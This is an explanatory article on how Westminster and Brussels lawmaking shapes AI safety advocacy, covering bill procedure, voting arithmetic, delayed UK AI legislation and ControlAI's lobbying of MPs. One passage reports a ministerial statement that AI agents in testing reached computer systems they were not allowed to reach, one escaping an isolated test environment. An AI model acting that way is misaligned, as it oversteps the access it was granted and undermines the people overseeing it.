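# How Westminster and Brussels institutions shape AI safety advocacy

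## How a law is made in each place, and who can stop it

AI safety advocacy is the work of campaign groups, charities and researchers who press governments to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Some of it concerns superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. Many advocates want binding regulation instead of voluntary commitments, meaning legal duties on AI developers that a public authority can enforce. In Europe they pursue it mainly in Westminster, the seat of the UK Parliament in London, and in Brussels, where the institutions of the European Union do most of their work.

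The UK has no frontier AI statute, and its government had not introduced a bill for one as of October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks), and the European Commission can enforce those duties.

The groups tend to specialise in one capital. In London, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, has focused since November 2024 on briefing members of Parliament individually. By its own count, it has briefed more than 150 of them, and more than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign. PauseAI UK, the British branch of a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on building the most powerful systems, and relies more on protests and volunteers who write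 to their representatives. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, has a policy team that follows the AI Act. The Future Society, another non-profit, works there on how the EU writes and applies its AI rules. SaferAI, based in Paris, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, do related work.

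Who each group needs to persuade depends on who can start, change, delay or stop a law. As an example, this section uses an imaginary rule that no company may release a frontier model until a public body has tested it.

### Westminster: ministers go first

A bill, or proposed law, becomes an act once both Houses of Parliament have passed it and the monarch has approved it. Voters elect the 650 members (MPs) of the House of Commons, and the party with a majority there forms the government. Any MP can introduce a bill, but a backbencher (an MP with no government or opposition front-bench post) has to use a private member's bill, which gets little parliamentary time and usually fails. To have a good chance of passing, a testing rule would have to be a government bill, which ministers introduce, so other ministers are the first people who can stop it.

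The department in charge of technology would have to bid for a slot in the government's programme for the next session of Parliament, which lasts about a year. The bid goes to the Cabinet's Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, which usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). The committee considers how well a bill fits the government's priorities, how far the preparation has got, and whether ministers could reach a similar outcome without legislation (*Legislative process*, the government's public guidance). A sceptical minister could argue that compulsory testing is unnecessary because the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that is not a regulator, already tests frontier models with their developers' voluntary cooperation.

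A second Cabinet committee has to agree the policy before the government's lawyers start drafting. About a month before the session begins, the Cabinet settles the programme, and the monarch announces it in the King's Speech. Until then, the UK government tells ministers to promise legislation only "when parliamentary time allows", and only if their colleagues have already agreed the policy. That phrase doesn't give advocates a date. The government can also introduce bills that weren't in the King's Speech at any time in the session, according to the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament.

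Even a bill with a slot needs the committee's clearance again before ministers can introduce it. The committee can postpone or drop a bill that is running late. Most of this happens out of public view, and a group that knows only backbenchers may not learn that its rule was dropped until the King's Speech leaves it out.

### The Commons, and how many rebels it takes

Once ministers introduce the bill, the Commons gives it a first reading, which is a formality, and then a second reading, which is a debate and vote on its principle. If the government loses this vote, the bill goes no further, but this is rare. The bill then goes to committee, usually a Public Bill Committee whose membership reflects the parties' strength in the whole House. The committee goes through the text line by line and can take evidence from outsiders, including advocacy groups. Members can propose amendments in committee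 and again at report stage, when the bill returns to the full chamber, as long as the amendments stay close to the bill's subject. At either stage, someone might try to change "before release" to "within three months of release" in a testing law, which would defeat most of its purpose. After report stage, the Commons holds a third reading, which is a last general debate and vote.

Select committees, by contrast, are cross-party groups of members who investigate a subject and make recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them, and the committees have no vote of their own on a bill.

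Whipping makes government bills hard to stop. A whip is a party manager who gets members to vote with the leadership, and the word also means the written voting instruction. The Institute for Government's *Whips* describes how the party underlines this instruction once, twice or three times to show how much the vote matters. A one-line whip requests attendance, while a three-line whip makes it essential. An MP who defies a three-line whip may lose the chance of promotion or even be removed from the parliamentary party. Labour suspended seven MPs in July 2024 for voting against the government on a child benefit limit, and four more a year later over welfare. Parties sometimes hold a free vote, with no instruction, traditionally on matters of conscience such as assisted dying.

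The number of rebels it takes to beat a government is simple to work out. Let G be the number of voting MPs on the government side, O everyone else who votes, and r the number of government MPs who switch sides. If all the other parties oppose the bill, the government loses when

G − r < O + r, that is, when r > (G − O) / 2.

The government's working majority is the number of its voting MPs minus the number of other voting MPs, so rebels need slightly more than half of it to defeat the government. On 24 August 2026 there were 403 voting Labour MPs and 236 others, a working majority of 167, according to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?*. (These numbers leave out the Speaker and deputies, who do not normally vote, and the seven Sinn Féin members, who do not take their seats.) If 84 Labour rebels joined the 236 others, they would defeat the government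 by 320 votes to 319. The Institute gives the figure as 83, but on its own numbers 83 rebels would leave the government one vote ahead. UK Parliament's *Sagal Abdi-Wali elected as Member of Parliament for Holborn and St Pancras* (2026) records that Labour won the Holborn and St Pancras by-election on 8 October, but this did not change the calculation.

When a government MP abstains, the government loses a vote but its opponents don't gain one. An abstention therefore reduces the government's majority by half as much as a switched vote, so it would take 168 Labour abstentions to have the same effect as 84 Labour MPs voting against the government.

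Rebels can also win concessions without a vote. In 2025 more than 120 MPs backed an amendment against the government's welfare bill. Ministers gave way twice, and the bill then passed by 335 to 260, with 49 Labour MPs still against, according to LabourList's *Welfare vote* (2025). White, in *Parliament has changed*, attributes this partly to good organisation, as WhatsApp helped the rebels gather numbers so fast that whips struggled to win them over one by one. White also notes that many Labour MPs hold marginal seats and have little prospect of ministerial office, which weakens the whips' hold over them.

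The welfare rebellion is only a limited guide to what MPs could do on AI. Many constituents were writing to their MPs because they feared losing money, and it isn't obvious that frontier model testing could prompt anything similar. The rebels were also trying to stop a bill that ministers had already introduced. Eighty-four determined MPs could threaten to vote down a weak AI bill, or could carry an amendment to one if the opposition parties joined them, but they could not make ministers introduce a bill.

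### The Lords, and what ministers can still do afterwards

The testing bill goes from the Commons to the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Most members are life peers, who sit for life and cannot pass on the title, and 26 are Church of England bishops and archbishops. On 29 April 2026, hereditary peers lost their right to sit (Full Fact, *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?*, 2026). The Lords takes the bill through the same stages, but two differences help an outsider with a good amendment. Any peer can take part in the committee stage, and parties enforce the whip less strictly than in the Commons, according to the Institute for Government.

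If the Lords changes the text, the bill goes back to the Commons, which can accept the changes, reject them or offer alternatives. The bill may pass between the two Houses several times, a stage members call ping-pong. Peers sometimes hold out. The UK Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 they voted by 219 to 144 to insist on amendments the Commons had already refused.

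But the Lords usually can't block a bill forever. Under the Parliament Act 1911, which Parliament tightened in 1949, the Commons can send a bill for royal approval without the Lords' agreement if it has passed the same bill in two successive sessions. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) calculates that this takes at least 13 months. Governments have used this procedure for ordinary bills only seven times, though peers often back down because they know it exists. The procedure does not cover bills that begin in the Lords, so a minister who expects peers to resist compulsory testing has good reason to start in the Commons.

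The Salisbury convention also limits the Lords, though a court could not enforce it. Under the convention, the Lords gives a second reading to a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's election manifesto, and does not pass "wrecking amendments" that defeat the bill's purpose, as King's College London's *The Salisbury Addison Convention* sets out. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, so a testing bill would have a fair claim to this protection. The strength of that claim is open to argument because the manifesto did not spell out what the regulation would contain.

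Royal Assent, the monarch's approval, is a formality, but an act may have no practical effect until ministers bring its provisions into force. They may also have to fill in the details through regulations, a form of secondary legislation. For the testing rule, regulations might define which models count as frontier models and which tests they must pass. A government that had lost interest could leave these regulations unwritten. Rough gives the recent example of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had made none by October 2026.

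### Brussels: one institution proposes, two decide

In Brussels, the same rule would start with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has one commissioner from each of the 27 member states. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, a power known as the right of initiative. In the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet, a simple majority of 14 states can request a proposal, according to the Council's *Voting system*. The European Parliament can make a similar request by a majority of its members. The Commission can refuse either request.

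The AI Act already requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. So the Commission would probably write the testing rule as an amendment to that act. Officials would draft it, very likely with help from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the commissioners would then adopt the proposal together. The Commission can also stop its own proposal by withdrawing it before the other two institutions have agreed on it, within limits that the EU's Court of Justice has set. In 2025 it withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm from AI.

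Parliament and the Council then each work out a position, and neither can pass the law alone. Voters in all 27 countries elect Parliament's 720 members, who sit in political groups that cross national lines. Parliament gives the proposal to one of its committees, or to two jointly. A single member, the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators, while the other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the proposal and negotiate over it. Members propose amendments and the committee votes. The full Parliament, called the plenary, can then approve, change or reject the result.

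This is a little like a Commons committee followed by report stage, except that no group in the European Parliament has a majority. Groups do tell their members how to vote, but no government falls or is embarrassed if a vote is lost. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, holds about a quarter of the seats. A rapporteur has to build a majority for each file, and a member from a small group can end up writing text that becomes law. An outside group with a well-drafted amendment therefore has a better chance of influencing the law this way than through most British backbenchers.

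### The Council's arithmetic

On the Council side, national officials negotiate the text before ministers see it. The member state that holds the Council presidency, which changes every six months, chairs the meetings and drafts the compromises. The usual threshold for approval is a qualified majority, the method behind about 80% of EU legislation. It requires two things at once, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*:

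- at least 55% of member states in favour, which means 15 of 27;
- those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

Opponents can block a law on population grounds if they include at least four member states that together have more than 35% of the EU's people. The four-state condition prevents three large countries from blocking a law by themselves. Any 13 states, however small, can also block a law by withholding their support, because it needs the support of 15. The combinations below use the 2026 population shares in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025).

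| States against the testing rule | Share of population | Do they block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.84% | No, only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 46.97% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Malta | 34.98% | No, just short of 35% |
| Germany, France, Denmark, Malta | 35.10% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.57% | Yes, only 14 states remain |

Germany and France can nearly block a law together, but they still need two partners. If one partner is tiny, the other must have at least about the population of Denmark. In the Commons, a government MP who abstains reduces the government's majority by half as much as one who votes against it, but in the Council an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A government that abstains because it is undecided about compulsory testing therefore helps to block it.

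Ministers have traditionally preferred to reach agreement without dissent, but EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) found in voting records from 2009 to 2025 that unanimous decisions have become less common. A blocking minority doesn't end a law's chances as a lost second reading does, because the presidency can rewrite the text and try to win over one of the blocking states. In the last row of the table, one small country would be enough.

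### Trilogue, adoption and the rules that follow

When Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, closed talks where the three settle a common text. Almost anything in the law can change at this stage, including the word "before" in the testing rule, and very few people take part. Parliament and the Council then each vote on the deal. If they can't agree, the treaties provide for a second reading and finally a conciliation committee, and the law fails if either institution rejects the outcome.

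The time this takes varies widely. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. It published the AI omnibus, a set of amendments delaying parts of that act, on 19 November 2025, and negotiators had a provisional deal by 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). They faced a deadline of 2 August, when the rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied. The first reading itself has no time limit, so opponents of a testing rule with no such deadline might only need to delay it.

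After a law is adopted, the Commission regains much of the control it gave up during the bargaining. The law can let it pass implementing acts, which set uniform ways of applying the law, and delegated acts, which supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to change the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, and committees of national experts vote on most implementing acts. Developers of general-purpose models can also follow a code of practice to show that they comply. A testing rule would probably leave many details to texts like these, including which tests to run, how long they last and who carries them out.

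Courts are the last check on a law, and they matter more in Brussels than in Westminster. The Court of Justice can annul an EU law, and a member state outvoted in the Council can ask it to. British courts can review ministers' regulations but cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a company that wanted to get rid of a British testing act would have to persuade Parliament to repeal it.

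## Who decides that a law is proposed

A vote or a veto only matters once somebody has proposed a law. British ministers have talked about proposing one on frontier AI since 2024 but haven't done it. In Brussels, the Commission proposed the AI Act and later a companion law on liability. It then withdrew the liability proposal and proposed changes to the AI Act. Neither the House of Commons nor the European Parliament had a vote on any of these decisions.

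### Two years of a promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary when Labour won, said that the party would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. He seemed to share much of the advocates' worry. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

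The commitment had softened by the King's Speech that July, when the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text of *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names a planned bill in square brackets after a promise on employment rights, but names none after the sentence on AI.

In early 2025 ministers delayed the bill, apparently to align with the new Trump administration, according to *UK Government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025), a note published that March by the law firm Lewis Silkin. US Vice-President JD Vance had recently told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

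That summer ministers postponed the bill again, this time by at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* relays a Guardian report that they wanted to replace a narrow bill on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a broader one that also covered copyright. This probably made the bill harder to deliver, because artists and AI companies were already fighting over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work, and ministers hadn't settled their own view. A rule on safety testing now had to wait for this largely unrelated dispute to be resolved.

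Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall took over technology. Ministers then talked less about a bill's contents and more about why Britain could manage without one. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* records that in November Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords that "AI is already regulated in the UK". In January Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in Kendall's department, was asked for a timetable and replied that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for an AI law, found this hard to reconcile with the government's other statements. He points out in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that ministers had themselves indicated that frontier AI needed targeted legislation.

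The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and none was an AI bill. The government instead spread AI measures across other bills. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) cites the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions. Three weeks later, in a Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a peer was still asking when the government would begin its consultation on AI regulation.

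The government never formally dropped the bill in these two years. This was awkward for its supporters, because a postponement gave them no vote to try to win.

### When the department goes too

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and, within about a week, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. The official explanation was that technology runs through every part of the economy and shouldn't have its own department (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September, three ministers set out in a letter where DSIT's work had gone. The table is based on *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

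| Work on AI and technology | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Business department, under Jonathan Reynolds |
| AI Security Institute; use of AI in the civil service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance |
| AI Economics Institute | The prime minister's office and the Treasury |
| Cyber security and oversight of the tech sector | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under Lisa Nandy |

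Narayan, now promoted, attends Cabinet and works in both the prime minister's office and the business department. The letter also said that, nearly two months after the announcement, a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and some staff didn't yet know where they would work.

A change like this undoes much of an advocacy group's work. A minister's successor doesn't have to honour what the minister said in private or in public. Kyle's statutory code, for example, bound nobody after he left. The officials who understood a proposal may also move to another subject. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in tech policy would have to talk to three times as many people as before and build their relationships from scratch. Another consultant had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

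It also became less clear which department would bid for a slot in the legislative programme. The experts on testing frontier models now work under the prime minister, while the business department handles AI investment and has reasons to keep the companies happy. If ministers put new duties into a cyber security bill, they would also have to involve Nandy's department.

The reorganisation could still help. AISI now sits at the centre of government, and a minister with AI in his title attends Cabinet, so a prime minister who wanted a frontier AI bill could probably get one moving faster than before. But Burnham may not want one. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he has said he had to be persuaded to have a Cabinet minister for AI at all, and that he did not commit to new laws when he set out four principles for AI on 30 November.

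Groups that had concentrated on backbenchers lost less in July than those that had concentrated on DSIT, because the same MPs were still in the Commons in September. But those MPs had no more power to start a bill than before.

### The government's case against a bill

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. The country lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

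The copyright half of this is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, but a developer with licences can train any model it likes. The law also has limited reach abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The point about infrastructure is sounder, but it doesn't help anyone in Britain worried about a model built in California.

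A better argument, which ministers often make, is that existing regulators can handle AI. In his January answer, Narayan listed data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply, and said that the great majority of systems should be regulated "at the point of use". This seems right for a recruitment tool or a medical device, where a specialist regulator knows what can go wrong. It fits frontier models less well, because some of the danger arises before anybody uses them. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 7 September, described a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got into real computer systems they weren't supposed to reach. One had broken out of an isolated test environment. All of this happened in testing or development, so a regulator that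 waits for the point of use would have acted too late. Narayan added that ordinary security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He may be right, but Britain has no frontier AI law that obliges developers to take those measures.

The government also points to AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. In another written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the time. But a body with a legal right to test models wouldn't depend on ministers to negotiate access each time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons Business,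 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Ministers could reply that companies tell a partner things they would hide from an inspector, which is possible but hard to test from outside.

The government's strongest argument is that most frontier developers are abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that US and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and are beyond British jurisdiction. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds made the argument again in December, saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. A British law could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, wherever its developer is based, as the AI Act does for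 the EU. But Britain is a much smaller market, and a company might prefer to release its model there late or not at all. Conditions of sale also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that such models make it impossible to be "an isolated island". These limits are a good reason to doubt that a British law would be enough, but a weaker reason to have no law, since Parliament could at least give AISI a right of access to models on sale in Britain.

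In the same speech, Narayan used history to argue for building expertise before passing laws. He said Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that this changed when it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example also supports the case for legislation, because Parliament created the inspectorate through the Factory Act 1833, which gave inspectors the power to enter mills. AISI has the experts but no equivalent power.

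Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary", and his statement to MPs that day raised the possibility of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to require organisations to report near misses involving AI. Advocates could therefore seek a change to a bill already in Parliament instead of a new frontier AI bill, which would need its own slot in the legislative programme. Such a change needs only willing ministers, provided that it stays close to the bill's subject. Narayan was less open to a ban on superintelligence. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill for one, the government said that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

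### How the Commission comes to propose something

The Commission's monopoly on proposals is in one way a stronger version of British ministers' control over the timetable. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce a bill, while a British backbencher can, although it will probably fail.

The Commission makes more of its preparation public, however. A new president sets out political guidelines and sends each commissioner a letter listing their tasks. Every year the Commission publishes a work programme of the proposals it intends to make or withdraw. For most major proposals, officials then publish a short paper on the problem and possible remedies, known as a call for evidence, and anyone has four weeks to respond. They often run a public consultation too, normally for 12 weeks.

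Officials also write an impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of several options, including doing nothing. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body with some outside members, reviews the assessment and can send it back. Other departments then comment on the draft law before the commissioners adopt it together.

Outside groups have several chances to influence a proposal while it is still a draft. In 2020, before it wrote the AI Act, the Commission consulted on a policy paper and received 1,215 responses, including 352 from companies and business associations and 160 from civil society groups. The process is fairly open, but by the time a call for evidence appears, the Commission has usually decided that it wants to act. A group that wants a law on a subject missing from the work programme has nothing to respond to.

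### Asking for a law

The European Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A majority of all its members (361 of 720) must vote for the request, so abstentions and absences in effect count against it. If the Commission refuses, it only has to give its reasons. In 2019, before she became Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to answer such requests with legislation, provided it respected the usual limits on EU action, but that promise isn't enforceable.

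Parliament used this power for AI in October 2020, when it asked for a law on ethical principles and another on liability. The liability request passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, but the ethics request probably had little influence, because von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019 and officials were already working on it. The liability request is more likely to have made a difference. The Commission cited Parliament's resolution when it proposed a liability directive in September 2022, nearly two years after the vote.

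Citizens can also ask the Commission to propose a law. Seven organisers from seven member states register a European citizens' initiative with the Commission, which can reject it if it falls clearly outside the Commission's powers. They then have 12 months to collect a million signatures from EU citizens, and must reach a minimum number in at least seven countries. If they succeed, Parliament holds a hearing, and the Commission has six months to say what action it will take, if any.

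The record of citizens' initiatives is discouraging for a small campaign. Reclaim Your Face, an initiative against mass surveillance with facial recognition and similar technology, finished far short of a million signatures in 2022. Its organisers did better in Parliament, where members were already working on the AI Act and wanted tight limits on facial recognition. End the Cage Age, an initiative against caged farming, collected about 1.4 million signatures, and the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023. When the Commission missed that deadline, the organisers took it to court. An AI safety group that could gather a million signatures in a year would probably already have other ways to get the Commission's attention.

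### A proposal withdrawn

The AI Liability Directive, which followed Parliament's 2020 request, was meant to help people claim compensation for harm from AI. Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if the evidence lies inside a system they can't examine. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

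In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Its reason had some merit, since national governments had made little progress in more than two years and the EU had meanwhile adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. But Parliament was still working on the proposal, and its rapporteur, the German conservative Axel Voss, objected strongly.

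The work programme came out within a day of Vance's speech in Paris, so many people suspected American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied it and said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, though London and Brussels both retreated from an AI law in the same few weeks.

Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the withdrawal. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission must justify withdrawing a proposal if Parliament or the Council asks, and cannot use withdrawal as a general veto, but the Commission still has wide discretion. Groups that wanted stricter liability rules could no longer push for amendments to the text. Their main formal option was to persuade Parliament to make another Article 225 request to the Commission, which had just withdrawn the proposal.

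### A finished law reopened

The Commission can also propose changes to a law that has already been passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the AI omnibus.

Its main change concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The proposal could have delayed them until 2 December 2027, though the Commission could have brought the date forward once everything was ready, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were running late. It had also come under heavy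 pressure from industry and some national governments to make the rules lighter.

The Commission took comments on the idea for four weeks that autumn but did not carry out a full impact assessment. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions protested. They had no way to stop the Commission from making the proposal and could only try to change it in the negotiations.

Groups that work on frontier AI lost less than other groups. The proposal left the duties of general-purpose model developers largely unchanged, and would have given the AI Office more power over some of the systems built on those models. But frontier AI groups could no longer treat the AI Act as settled, because the Commission had reopened one part and could reopen another.

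### Who gets the meetings

Both systems give a few people control over what becomes a proposal, so it matters whom those people meet. In Britain, departments publish records of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza used these records to count ministers' meetings on AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. There were at least 530 across all departments, and about one was with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) accounted for 314, or roughly five a week. Industry had 8.7 meetings at DSIT for every one with anybody else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

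The authors declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. The conflict doesn't make the count wrong, but somebody else should repeat the count before anyone relies on the exact figures.

The comparison with ControlAI is also a bit unfair to ministers, as lgonza and the other author acknowledge. ControlAI spends most of its effort on backbenchers and peers, and the records don't include meeting requests that were refused. They also omit special advisers and informal contacts, so both sides may have had more access than the count suggests. For example, ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office. The gap between industry and all other groups at DSIT is stronger evidence than the single ControlAI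 meeting because it doesn't depend on one group's strategy.

In Brussels, commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of departments have published records of their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI in these records for 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Industry therefore had about 6.5 times as many meetings as everyone else combined, a slightly lower ratio than at DSIT. In the open consultation of 2020, business responses outnumbered those from civil society by only about two to one.

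The two counts are weak evidence that the Commission is more open to advocates than British ministers are. The British count covers politicians, while the Brussels count also includes senior officials, whose counterparts in London mostly don't appear in ministers' records. In 2025 the Commission extended its disclosure rules to lower-level managers, so a newer count would include many meetings that an older one missed. The counts also cover different periods. In 2023 EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, which gave every company affected by it a reason to ask for a meeting, whereas British ministers in 2025 had no bill to discuss. Both counts also depend on judgments about which meetings were about AI and who belonged to industry, which isn't always obvious when a charity or think tank takes money from technology companies.

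## Pledges and letters from members of the UK Parliament

Ministers decide whether to introduce a bill, but a small group struggles to get meetings with them. ControlAI has instead put most of its British effort into a pledge campaign, which asks MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to sign a short statement. The signatures have no legal force, but ControlAI hopes that each one will make the next politician more willing to sign, and that ministers will eventually find the list hard to ignore.

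### From a cold email to a signature

The campaign has five steps, which lgonza lists as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

ControlAI's staff had no contacts in Parliament, so they emailed members who had never heard of them and kept following up when nobody answered. García Martínez (2025), who gave most of the briefings, found in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that this reached more people than looking for members already interested in AI. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems, so few offices have anyone with time to read up on AI.

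A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The advisers begin with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They show the politician the list of signatories, because a stranger from a campaign group can't make the claim credible alone. Then they explain why developers don't fully understand their own systems, ask the politician to support the campaign, and ask whether a colleague might want a briefing too.

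Politicians who sign endorse the 2023 warning and agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also call on the UK to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and staffers initially told ControlAI nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did this work. Of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed, up from about a third a year earlier.

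That high success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. An MP who sets aside 45 minutes for AI risk is probably easier to persuade than one who ignores the emails, so ControlAI couldn't expect to win half the Commons by briefing everyone in it. The briefings also don't explain every signature. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different uncommitted politician, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving more than 40 people who signed without a meeting or before one began. lgonza credits constituents' emails with only five to ten signatures. Colleagues may account for many of the others, since García Martínez says supporters began introducing the campaign to each other once there were 40 or 50 of them.

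García Martínez also says that support grew faster after that point, but the totals suggest that growth slowed again in 2026. If a third of the roughly 70 politicians briefed by May 2025 had signed, the campaign gained about 75 names in the seven months to December, when it passed 100. It gained about 25 in the next five months, and in August ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put the total at "over 125". ControlAI may have already recruited the members who were easiest to persuade. Its staff may also have had less time for recruiting, because *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) set turning support into policy as the group's British aim for the year.

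Some signatories have taken the later steps. Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, argued for a ban on superintelligence in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne (2026) wrote that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, made a similar case in the AI publication Transformer. Others have proposed an amendment to a government bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI drew up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

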